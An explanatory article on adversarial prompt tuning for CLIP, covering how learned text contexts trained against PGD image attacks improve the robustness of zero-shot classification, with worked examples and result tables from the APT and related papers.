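# Learning adversarially robust text prompt contexts for frozen CLIP models

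## What is a prompt context, and how is CLIP attacked through images?

Adversarial prompt tuning is a family of methods for protecting image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make CLIP choose the wrong class for a picture. The usual defence retrains the network on attacked pictures, but adversarial prompt tuning leaves the network unchanged and learns part of the text that CLIP compares with the picture. It combines two older lines of work, prompt learning and adversarial training.

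### Two encoders and a softmax

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million images, each paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two encoders, which are neural networks that turn an input into a vector of numbers. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer (ViT). In a name such as ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the "base" model size, and "32" is the width in pixels of the patches the transformer cuts the image into. The text encoder is also a transformer. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so images and sentences are represented in the same vector space.

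CLIP measures closeness in that space by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, raising the cosine similarity of each true pair and lowering that of every wrong pairing in the batch.

A classifier then comes almost for free. The user writes one sentence per class, and the text encoder turns the $K$ sentences into vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The image encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. The probability of class $i$ is a softmax over the cosines:

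$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f(x))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(w_j, f(x))/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, a single number that CLIP learned in training, sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's gets $e^3$, or about 20, times the probability, so a difference of a few hundredths can make one class nearly certain and the other nearly impossible.

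This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. The text vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, and the user computes them once and reuses them for every image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

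### From hand-written templates to learned contexts

A bare class name is often ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, not an athlete. The internet captions CLIP was trained on are also rarely one word long. Radford and colleagues therefore put the class name into a hand-written template, "a photo of a [CLASS]", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

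*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues) calls everything in a prompt except the class name its *context*. Finding a good context by hand is slow and unpredictable. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. The paper's method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces this manual search by learning the context from data.

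CoOp works because the text encoder never handles words as such. It first looks up each token, a word or piece of a word, in a table of word embeddings, vectors of 512 numbers. CoOp skips the lookup for the context and inserts $M$ vectors of that size directly:

$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\text{CLASS}_i]$$

$M$ is the context length. The vectors can be anywhere in the embedding space and need not match any of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary. Training uses ordinary labelled images. For each image, CoOp computes the class probabilities with the softmax above and takes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$ of the correct class. It then backpropagates the loss through the whole text encoder and updates only the $M$ vectors. The text encoder's weights stay frozen, but they still affect the gradient. This seems to matter, since learning a correction to the text encoder's *output* gained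 at most 2.75 points on ImageNet, against 4.77 for CoOp.

A *unified context* is one sequence of vectors shared by all classes, while a *class-specific context* is a separate sequence for each class. With $M = 16$, the unified version has 16 × 512 = 8,192 learned numbers whatever the dataset, and the class-specific version has about 8.2 million for ImageNet. The class-specific version needs more data. Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly did worse than the unified version with fewer than eight labelled images per class, though it did better on some narrow subjects such as flowers and aircraft.

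With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat the hand-written templates by about 15 points on average over eleven datasets. However, the learned contexts are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest real word to each learned vector, and for pets they found "fluffy" and "paw" among strings that made no sense together. They also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on the same small ImageNet sample, and accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%, so adjusting the text was safer with little data. CoOp was trained only on clean images and was not designed to resist attacks.

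### Attacking the image

An adversarial image $z$ is a slightly altered copy of an image $x$ that CLIP puts in the wrong class. If $y$ is the correct class, $z$ has to meet two conditions:

$$\arg\max_i \cos(w_i, f(z)) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

The second expression is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to one step, and 4/255 by up to four. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and says that a user paying close attention might notice 4/255. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each in the most harmful direction.

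Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds that direction step by step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step is

$$z^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( z^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left( \nabla_z L(z^{(t)}, y) \right) \right)$$

Here $L$ is the same cross-entropy loss as before, but the attacker tries to increase it. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attacker repeats this a few or a hundred times, often starting from a random point within the limit.

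Computing the gradient requires full access to the network, so the attack is called *white-box*. With CLIP, the attacker also needs a text prompt, because the loss contains the class vectors $w_i$, which CLIP computes from text. This *attack prompt* can differ from the *inference prompt*, which the model uses to classify.

A *standard encoder*, meaning CLIP's image encoder as originally released, has virtually no resistance to attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tested a ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets and found that its average accuracy fell from 73.1% on unmodified images to 0.0% on images attacked with a budget of 2/255.

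### Measuring robustness

Those two figures are examples of the field's two basic measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. A robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its budget are also reported, since a better attack might have succeeded on more of the images.

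Researchers disagree about how much a gradient-based attack can improve on PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other attacks relying on gradients would not do much better. However, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the model is very confident. PGD then stalls, and the model looks robust when it isn't. Rescaling a model's scores, which in CLIP is done by the temperature, can cause or fix this problem without changing any of the model's decisions.

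Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect. The third, FAB, is another white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for a new defence, and robust accuracy measured with PGD alone deserves some caution.

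### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most successful general defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this change. PGD approximates the inner maximisation. Ten PGD steps require ten forward and backward passes through the network before each update. Each update changes the weights, so the next attack must be computed from scratch.

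Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, argue that the computation required makes adversarial training difficult to apply to large vision-language models, and Li and colleagues call fine-tuning prohibitive for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. CLIP is far smaller. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder with ten-step PGD, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. Radford and colleagues had trained their largest Vision Transformer on 256 GPUs for 12 days, so the fine-tuning would take roughly six days on one GPU. For CLIP, lost accuracy is a bigger problem than compute. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains that ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between image and text vectors that zero-shot classification depends on.

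Two methods repair part of that damage. Each produces a *robust encoder*, a CLIP image encoder with adversarially fine-tuned weights. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao and colleagues, 2022) proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which fine-tunes the image encoder so that attacked ImageNet images stay close to the text vector of their correct class and away from the others. The loss uses only ImageNet's class names, so it does not stop the vectors for other subjects from shifting. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises $\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|f(z) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$, the largest squared distance between the new encoder's vector for the attacked image $z$ and the original encoder's vector for the clean image $x$.

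The table gives average accuracy (%) on the 13 datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues held out from fine-tuning. They used a ViT-L/14 and the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Image encoder | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
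| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget. Its robustness is similar, except that the version trained at 2/255 is clearly less robust than TeCoA against attacks at 4/255. The name TeCoA can also refer to encoders trained differently. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original recipe was two-step PGD at 1/255 for ten epochs (passes through the training data), while later work uses ten-step PGD for two epochs because it performs better.

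### The eleven datasets

Most results on learned contexts come from the eleven datasets that Zhou and colleagues assembled for CoOp. Li and colleagues use all eleven, and Zhang and colleagues use eight. The templates below are the baseline that a learned context must outperform.

| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Hand-written template |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general objects | 1,000 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
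| Caltech101 | general objects | 100 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of pet. |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| Flowers102 | flowers | 102 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of flower. |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | a photo of [CLASS], a type of food. |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of aircraft. |
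| SUN397 | scenes | 397 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| DTD | textures | 47 | [CLASS] texture. |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]. |
| UCF101 | human actions, from video frames | 101 | a photo of a person doing [CLASS]. |

Papers usually report an average that weights every dataset equally, so EuroSAT, with ten classes, counts as much as ImageNet, with a thousand. This makes learned contexts look slightly better, since CoOp's gain over the template was above 45 points on EuroSAT and under five on ImageNet.

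### Why change only the text?

CLIP already accepts text as input, so a learned context requires no new weights or changes to the architecture. One frozen copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors. A unified context of 16 vectors has 8,192 numbers, compared with 63 million in CLIP's base text encoder alone. A learned context also adds no computation when classifying images, because the user still computes the class vectors once and stores them.

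Li and colleagues' APT and Zhang and colleagues' AdvPT both turn this into a defence. APT generates new attacks on the model throughout training, while AdvPT learns from a stored set of attacked images. In both, the image encoder still maps an attacked image to the same vector as before, and training can change only the $K$ text vectors that vector is compared with.

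## How can changing the text help against an attack on the image?

New text vectors change the direction along which CLIP compares two classes. An attacker may be able to push the image's vector far in some directions but only slightly in others. If so, a classifier that relies on the directions in which the vector moves less will get more answers right under attack.

### The text vectors form a linear classifier

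Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so scaling them all to length 1 changes nothing. Let $u$ be the scaled image vector and $\hat{w}_i$ the scaled text vector of class $i$. The cosine is then the inner product $\langle u, \hat{w}_i \rangle$: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For the true class $y$ and a rival class $c$, the *score gap* is the difference between the two cosines:

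$$g_c = \langle u, \hat{w}_y \rangle - \langle u, \hat{w}_c \rangle = \langle u, d_c \rangle, \qquad d_c = \hat{w}_y - \hat{w}_c$$

CLIP answers correctly when this gap is positive for every rival. The image vectors with a gap of exactly zero form a flat boundary at right angles to $d_c$, so the text affects the decision only through the directions $d_c$. In this sense the text vectors are the weights of a linear classifier. The cross-entropy loss also depends only on the gaps:

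$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{-g_c/\tau}\Big)$$

A context that shifted all the text vectors equally would barely help, because the differences between them would stay the same. The context has to move the text vectors relative to one another. Even a unified context can do this, because the text encoder processes it together with the class name, so the same learned vectors can push "boxer" and "pug" in different directions.

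Still, learning a context doesn't give full control over the directions. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs of classes, and the 8,192 numbers in a unified context of 16 vectors have to set the directions for all of them through a frozen text encoder. A linear layer trained directly on the image vectors doesn't have this restriction, so Radford and colleagues treat the accuracy of a fully trained linear layer as a rough upper limit for what text can achieve. On most datasets, CLIP's accuracy with hand-written prompts was 10 to 25 points below that limit on unmodified images, which left considerable room for better text. Li and colleagues later trained such a layer on attacked images as a comparison for APT.

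### How an attack closes the gap

An attack that moves the image vector from $u$ to $u + \Delta$ changes the gap by $\langle \Delta, d_c \rangle$. The image, the encoder and the budget $\varepsilon$ determine which movements $\Delta$ are possible, while the text, through $d_c$, determines how much each one changes the gap.

For small budgets, calculus gives the size of the damage. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $u$ with respect to the pixel values. Each entry of $J^\top d_c$ is then the effect of one pixel value on the gap. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the gap by about

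$$\varepsilon \, \| J^\top d_c \|_1$$

which is the budget times the sum of the absolute effects. Over some 150,000 pixel values, negligible effects can add up. To close a gap of 0.05 with a budget of 4/255, the attacker needs an average effect of only about 0.00002 per value, meaning that turning one value all the way from 0 to 1 would change the gap by 0.00002. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, because $J$ changes along with the image. That is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

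A direction is robust if the gap on the unmodified image is large compared with the drop an attacker can cause. Training a context on attacked images favours such directions, because the loss stays low only if the gaps are still positive after the attack. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) applies similar reasoning to ordinary image classifiers. It defines a robustness score for directions in a trained network's last layer of features and looks for the subspace with the highest guaranteed score.

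### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has the two-coordinate vector $u = (0.5, 0.4)$, ignoring the scaling to length 1. The attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 0.6 and the second by up to 0.1. If the text gives the direction $d = (a, b)$, the worst attack lowers the gap by $0.6|a| + 0.1|b|$.

| Direction $d$ | Gap before the attack | Largest drop | Gap after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
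| (1, 0.25) | 0.6 | 0.625 | −0.025 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The direction (1, 0.25) relies mostly on the coordinate that the attacker controls, and the attack succeeds. With (0.5, 1), the gap starts out nearly the same but stays well above zero for the same image and attack limit. Relying on the second coordinate alone gives a small example of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. It leaves the largest gap after the attack but ignores the first coordinate, so the gap on the unmodified image shrinks to 0.4, and another image with a weak second coordinate might be misclassified without any attack.

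If the attacker moves both coordinates by 2, the gap after the attack is $0.5a + 0.4b - 2|a| - 2|b|$. This is negative for every direction, so no text can protect this image.

The example has a single image, whereas a context learns its directions from a set of training classes. A direction that works for those classes may fail for others. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial data, also two-dimensional. One coordinate carries the real difference between the classes, with their centres 3 apart. The other is a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate the training classes even better, with their centres 6 apart. Adversarial training turned the direction towards the shortcut, where the same attack does less damage relative to the distance between the centres. On new classes the shortcut pointed the opposite way, and robust accuracy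 was 0%.

### The encoder sets the limit

How much a context can gain depends on how far the image encoder lets the vector move. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a condition under which a linear classifier on frozen features is safe. In the notation used here, no attack can change a correct answer if every possible movement satisfies

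$$\|\Delta\|_2 < \min_{c \neq y} \frac{\langle u, d_c \rangle}{\|d_c\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the image vector to the nearest class boundary. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a movement of length $\|\Delta\|_2$ changes the gap by at most $\|\Delta\|_2 \|d_c\|_2$.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-dimensional example shows. The boundaries for (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 1) are both 0.58 away from the image vector, and the attacker can move the vector by up to 0.61. The theorem therefore guarantees neither, yet one of them withstands the attack. The theorem accounts only for the length of the movement, but a context can exploit its direction. The condition was also stricter than necessary in experiments by Nern and colleagues. With an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes,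 42.2% of test images from the related CIFAR-10 dataset withstood the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

Nern and colleagues also bound how much an attack can raise the loss, by multiplying the average movement of the features by the length of the longest weight vector and a constant. In an ordinary linear classifier, shorter weight vectors tighten this bound. This isn't possible in CLIP, because its text vectors always have length 1 and the temperature is fixed. The bound on the average rise in loss is therefore $2/\tau$ times the average movement, whatever the prompt. A good context may keep the actual rise well below the bound, but only changing the image encoder can lower the bound itself.

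The experiments suggest how much the movement matters. Nern and colleagues took one encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier to its features for each of three other datasets.

| Dataset | Average worst-case movement of the features | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 15.7 | 92 | 16 |
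| Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) | 53.2 | 87 | 0 |

On ImageNet itself, the average movement was 1.27. The encoder was much steadier on images like those it had trained on than on enlarged low-resolution pictures, which Nern and colleagues attribute to the difference between the datasets. This gap was not apparent from the clean accuracies. A robust encoder for CLIP may likewise be much steadier on some of the eleven datasets than on others. But Nern and colleagues fitted only one classifier per dataset and training method, so these figures do not prove that every other direction would also have failed.

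*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) gives a way to prove that no classifier using an encoder's output can withstand an attack. Suppose an attacker can alter an image of a dog and an image of a cat, each within the budget, so that the encoder gives both the same vector. No classifier that sees only this vector, linear or not, can label both images correctly. If the encoder is linear and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker needs the smallest budget when both altered images have the features of the originals' midpoint. That budget is half the length of the part of the originals' difference that the encoder preserves, so it shrinks as the encoder discards more of the difference.

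Bhagoji and colleagues computed these limits for small networks and two classes at a time, using images of handwritten digits and clothing. They needed a purpose-built algorithm because PGD was ineffective at finding collisions. Their work shows that such a limit exists for any learned context, but they did not compute it for CLIP.

A standard encoder seems to be close to the hopeless case. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks heavily distort CLIP's image vectors, and they attribute the model's lack of robustness to this. Adversarial fine-tuning with FARE reduced the distortion. A larger training budget reduced it further, but also moved the vectors of unmodified images further from their original positions. A context would probably help most on an encoder that already restricts the attacker, but unevenly. Li and colleagues did find that APT failed to improve on the templates when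 the encoder lacked robust training.

### Six prompts against six attacks

APT grew out of an experiment by Li and colleagues. They took a ViT-B/32 encoder made robust with TeCoA and wrote six prompts: the bare class name, three English phrases, and two strings of random letters or digits. They tested each prompt at inference on adversarial images computed with each of the six, giving 36 combinations. The attack was 100-step PGD, evidently with a budget of 4/255, since this encoder averages 10.3% with the hand-written templates at 4/255 and 32.1% at 1/255.

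The table shows robust accuracy (%), averaged over the eleven datasets. Each row is an inference prompt and each column is an attack prompt. The lowest value in each row is in bold.

| Inference prompt | Class name only | "a photo of a" | "an image of a" | "this is a photo of a" | Random letters | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLASS] | **9.97** | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
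| a photo of a [CLASS] | 11.32 | **10.40** | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| an image of a [CLASS] | 11.16 | 10.47 | **10.42** | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| this is a photo of a [CLASS] | 11.45 | **10.55** | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| nsek ljsd iofw enjk [CLASS] | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | **8.53** | 9.59 |
| 9765 2346 1231 0897 [CLASS] | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | **9.40** |

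In five of the six rows, the attack is strongest when the attacker uses the same prompt as the model. The exception is "this is a photo of a", where the attack using "a photo of a" is stronger by 0.06 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

The linear view explains this pattern. An attacker using another prompt has a different direction, $d'$, and changes each pixel value to shrink the gap along $d'$. For small budgets, the model's real gap then drops by about $\varepsilon \langle \text{sign}(J^\top d'), J^\top d \rangle$. This never exceeds $\varepsilon \| J^\top d \|_1$, the drop from a matching attack, and equals it when changing any pixel value raises or lowers both gaps together. The three English phrases are almost interchangeable when used to attack one another, presumably because they give nearly the same directions. Random letters give different directions, and attacks computed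 from random letters leave the English phrases about three points more robust.

An attacker who learns the model's prompt can erase those three points, so they are not real protection. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs the user's prompt to mount a strong attack. A fair test of any context therefore has to give the attacker that same context, or the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

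The relevant value for comparing inference prompts is the lowest in each row, which ranges from 8.53% for random letters to 10.55% for "this is a photo of a". Changing only the words, with the same encoder and budget, therefore made a difference of two points. From this, Li and colleagues hypothesised that robustness is sensitive to the prompt and that training could find a better one.

The evidence for that hypothesis was fairly weak. Most of the two-point difference is between sensible prompts and gibberish, and the three English phrases are within 0.15 points of one another. Random letters probably also lower clean accuracy, and a model that misclassifies more unmodified images will classify fewer attacked ones correctly, even if its directions are no easier to attack. On the other hand, six prompts are a tiny sample of the possible contexts, and nobody had designed any of them to resist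 an attack.

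## How does APT learn a context while attacking the model?

APT (Adversarial Prompt Tuning) combines CoOp's learned context with adversarial training. It starts each update of the context with a new attack on the model, using the current context as the attack prompt.

### The prompt and its parameters

Li and colleagues took the form of the prompt from CoOp. For class $j$ it is

$$t_j = [V]_{1,j} [V]_{2,j} \dots [V]_{M,j} [\text{CLASS}_j]$$

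Each $[V]$ is a learned vector of 512 numbers, while the class name's embeddings stay fixed. The vectors have the index $j$ in this class-specific form but not in a unified context.

A unified context therefore has $512M$ learned numbers and a class-specific one has $512MK$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Unified, M = 16 | Class-specific, M = 1 | Class-specific, M = 16 |
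|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 8,192 | 5,120 | 81,920 |
| DTD | 47 | 8,192 | 24,064 | 385,024 |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 8,192 | 100,352 | 1,605,632 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8,192 | 512,000 | 8,192,000 |

A class-specific context with one vector per class has more parameters than a unified context of sixteen vectors on every dataset except EuroSAT. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the unified context takes up 32 kilobytes, and a class-specific context for ImageNet with sixteen vectors per class takes up about 33 megabytes.

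A unified context fits in front of any class name, including names that were not in the training data, but a class-specific context has no vectors for a new class. Li and colleagues therefore had to leave class-specific contexts out of their tests on other datasets.

### The objective

Let $v$ be the context and $t(v)$ the set of prompts built from it. APT looks for

$$\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, t(v), y) \right]$$

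APT uses the min-max formulation of adversarial training, but learns the context instead of the network's weights. The attack changes only the image to maximize the loss, while training changes only the context to minimize the same loss, computed with the same prompts.

$L$ is the cross-entropy over CLIP's class probabilities. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write this loss for APT with a softmax over plain cosines, without the temperature $\tau$. Li and colleagues also omit $\tau$ from their formulas, for simplicity. An implementation needs it, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it, no class on ImageNet could get a probability above about 0.7%, even if the image embedding matched its class's text embedding perfectly and pointed directly away from the other 999.

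The loss has no term for clean images, so accuracy on them has to come from training on attacked images, which look almost the same as the originals. Li and colleagues mention that the same scheme could use other forms of adversarial training, such as TRADES, which also penalises the model when its outputs for a clean image and its attacked version differ.

### One training iteration

An iteration starts with a batch of 32 labelled images and goes through four steps.

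1. **Compute the class vectors.** APT puts the current context in front of each class name and runs all $K$ prompts through the text encoder.
2. **Attack the images.** Starting from a random change within the budget, PGD takes three steps of size $2\varepsilon/3$ to raise the loss. The context stays fixed during these steps, so the class vectors from step 1 serve for the whole attack.
3. **Compute the loss.** The image encoder turns the attacked images into vectors, and APT computes their cross-entropy against the same class vectors.
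4. **Update the context.** APT backpropagates the loss through the frozen text encoder to the context and sets $v \leftarrow v - \eta \nabla_v L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The context is slightly different for the next batch, and PGD attacks this new context. Li and colleagues call this the "on-the-fly" strategy and chose it over one that uses a fixed attack prompt and one that also perturbs the text.

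Three steps of $2\varepsilon/3$ add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, so even this short attack can move a pixel value from one end to the other. After each step, PGD has to bring every change back within $\pm\varepsilon$ and keep the resulting pixel values between 0 and 1. The published pseudo-code swaps the minimum and maximum in both operations, so following it literally would turn every image black.

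Step 4 treats the attacked image as a constant, even though the attack depended on the context. Mądry and colleagues justified this for adversarial training with Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst-case image. Three steps of PGD only approximate that image, so the update is also approximate.

### What the update does to the text vectors

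The gradient itself shows how the attack shapes the context. Let $u'$ be the image vector after the attack, scaled to length 1, and let $p_i$ be the probability the model gives class $i$. For one image with the true class $y$, differentiating the cross-entropy gives

$$\nabla_v L = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y] \right) \left( \frac{\partial \hat{w}_i}{\partial v} \right)^{\top} u'$$

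The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The matrix $\partial \hat{w}_i / \partial v$ describes how the text vector of class $i$ changes with the context, and the frozen text encoder determines it.

Suppose that after the attack, the model gives a picture of a dog the probabilities 0.3 for dog, 0.6 for wolf and 0.1 for fox. The factors in front are then −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Gradient descent goes against the gradient, so it pushes the text vector for "dog" towards the attacked image with weight 0.7. It pushes the vectors for "wolf" and "fox" away with weights 0.6 and 0.1, so the stronger push is on "wolf", the class that the attacker used. If the attack had failed and "dog" still had a probability near 1, all three factors would be close to zero and the image would barely affect the context.

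The factors always add up to zero, so a change that moved all the text vectors equally would cancel out of the gradient. With a unified context, each step is also a compromise between "dog", "wolf" and "fox", because all three share the same 8,192 numbers.

With class-specific contexts, the context of class $i$ receives only the $i$-th term of the sum, so it needs no such compromise. This also makes it slower to learn. A batch of 32 images contains at most 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so at least 968 contexts are only pushed away from other classes' images, usually very slightly. In 50 epochs with 16 images per class, each class-specific context is pulled towards images of its own class 800 times, whereas a unified context learns from all 800,000 image presentations. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the class-specific version's larger number of parameters, which makes it overfit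 when data is scarce. They recommend the unified version for small training sets and the class-specific one for large ones.

### Training and test settings

The main experiments use a ViT-B/32 image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust, together with CLIP's original text encoder. The budgets are 1/255 and 4/255, and the code loads a robust encoder that matches the budget. With a standard encoder, APT brought no gain and training sometimes collapsed.

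Li and colleagues trained the context with stochastic gradient descent, using a learning rate that started at 0.002 and fell along a cosine curve. The number of epochs depended on how many labelled images each class had.

| Training images per class | 1 | 4 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs on ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 (with 100 images per class) |
| Epochs on the other ten datasets | 50 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

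They trained for fewer epochs on ImageNet, and used at most 100 images per class, because they lacked the computing power for more. ImageNet still gets far more updates than the small datasets. At 16 images per class, it has 16,000 training images, or 500 batches per epoch and 25,000 updates in total. EuroSAT has 160 images, or five batches per epoch and 1,000 updates in total. All reported scores come from the context at the end of training, rather than from the epoch with the best test result.

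The test attack is much more thorough than the training attack:

| | Training attack | Test attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 3 | 100 |
| Step size | 2ε/3 | ε/4 |
| Step size at a budget of 4/255 | 2.67/255 | 1/255 |
| Attack prompt | the context at that point in training | the finished context |

The last row matters most for a fair test, because attacks in the six-prompt experiment were much weaker when the attack prompt differed from the inference prompt. The official code, TreeLLi's *APT* repository on GitHub, uses the inference prompt for the attack by default. Its test budget also defaults to the training budget, so a context trained at 4/255 is normally tested at 4/255.

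### The position of the class name

The class name does not have to come last. Li and colleagues also trained contexts with the name at the front and in the middle, using 16 vectors, 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255. These are the average accuracies (%) over the eleven datasets, with robust accuracy measured by the 100-step PGD attack:

| Context and measure | Name at the front | Name in the middle | Name at the end |
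|---|---|---|---|
| Unified, clean | 51.16 | 51.91 | 51.06 |
| Unified, robust | 20.04 | 20.16 | 20.19 |
| Class-specific, clean | 54.09 | 54.21 | 54.21 |
| Class-specific, robust | 20.56 | 20.68 | 20.68 |

Across positions, robust accuracy varies by at most 0.15 points and clean accuracy by at most 0.85, and Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They chose the end position because it is simple and, in their view, slightly better, although the middle gave the unified context its highest clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues kept the end position when they extended APT to several contexts at once.

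The design of CLIP's text encoder may explain why the position matters so little. Each token in a prompt receives information only from earlier tokens. CLIP takes the class vector from a marker after the last word, which receives information from both the context and the class name, whatever their order.

### What the learned vectors resemble

Each learned context vector can be matched to the closest entry in the vocabulary. For CoOp, which learns its contexts from clean images, this gave a few plausible words, such as "fluffy" for pets. Li and colleagues did the same for APT and found no clear link between the words and the datasets. The sixteen entries for ImageNet include "optimizing", "daisies", "hashtags" and "artillery". Those for Food101, a dataset of dishes, include "yourselves", "councillor" and "legally".

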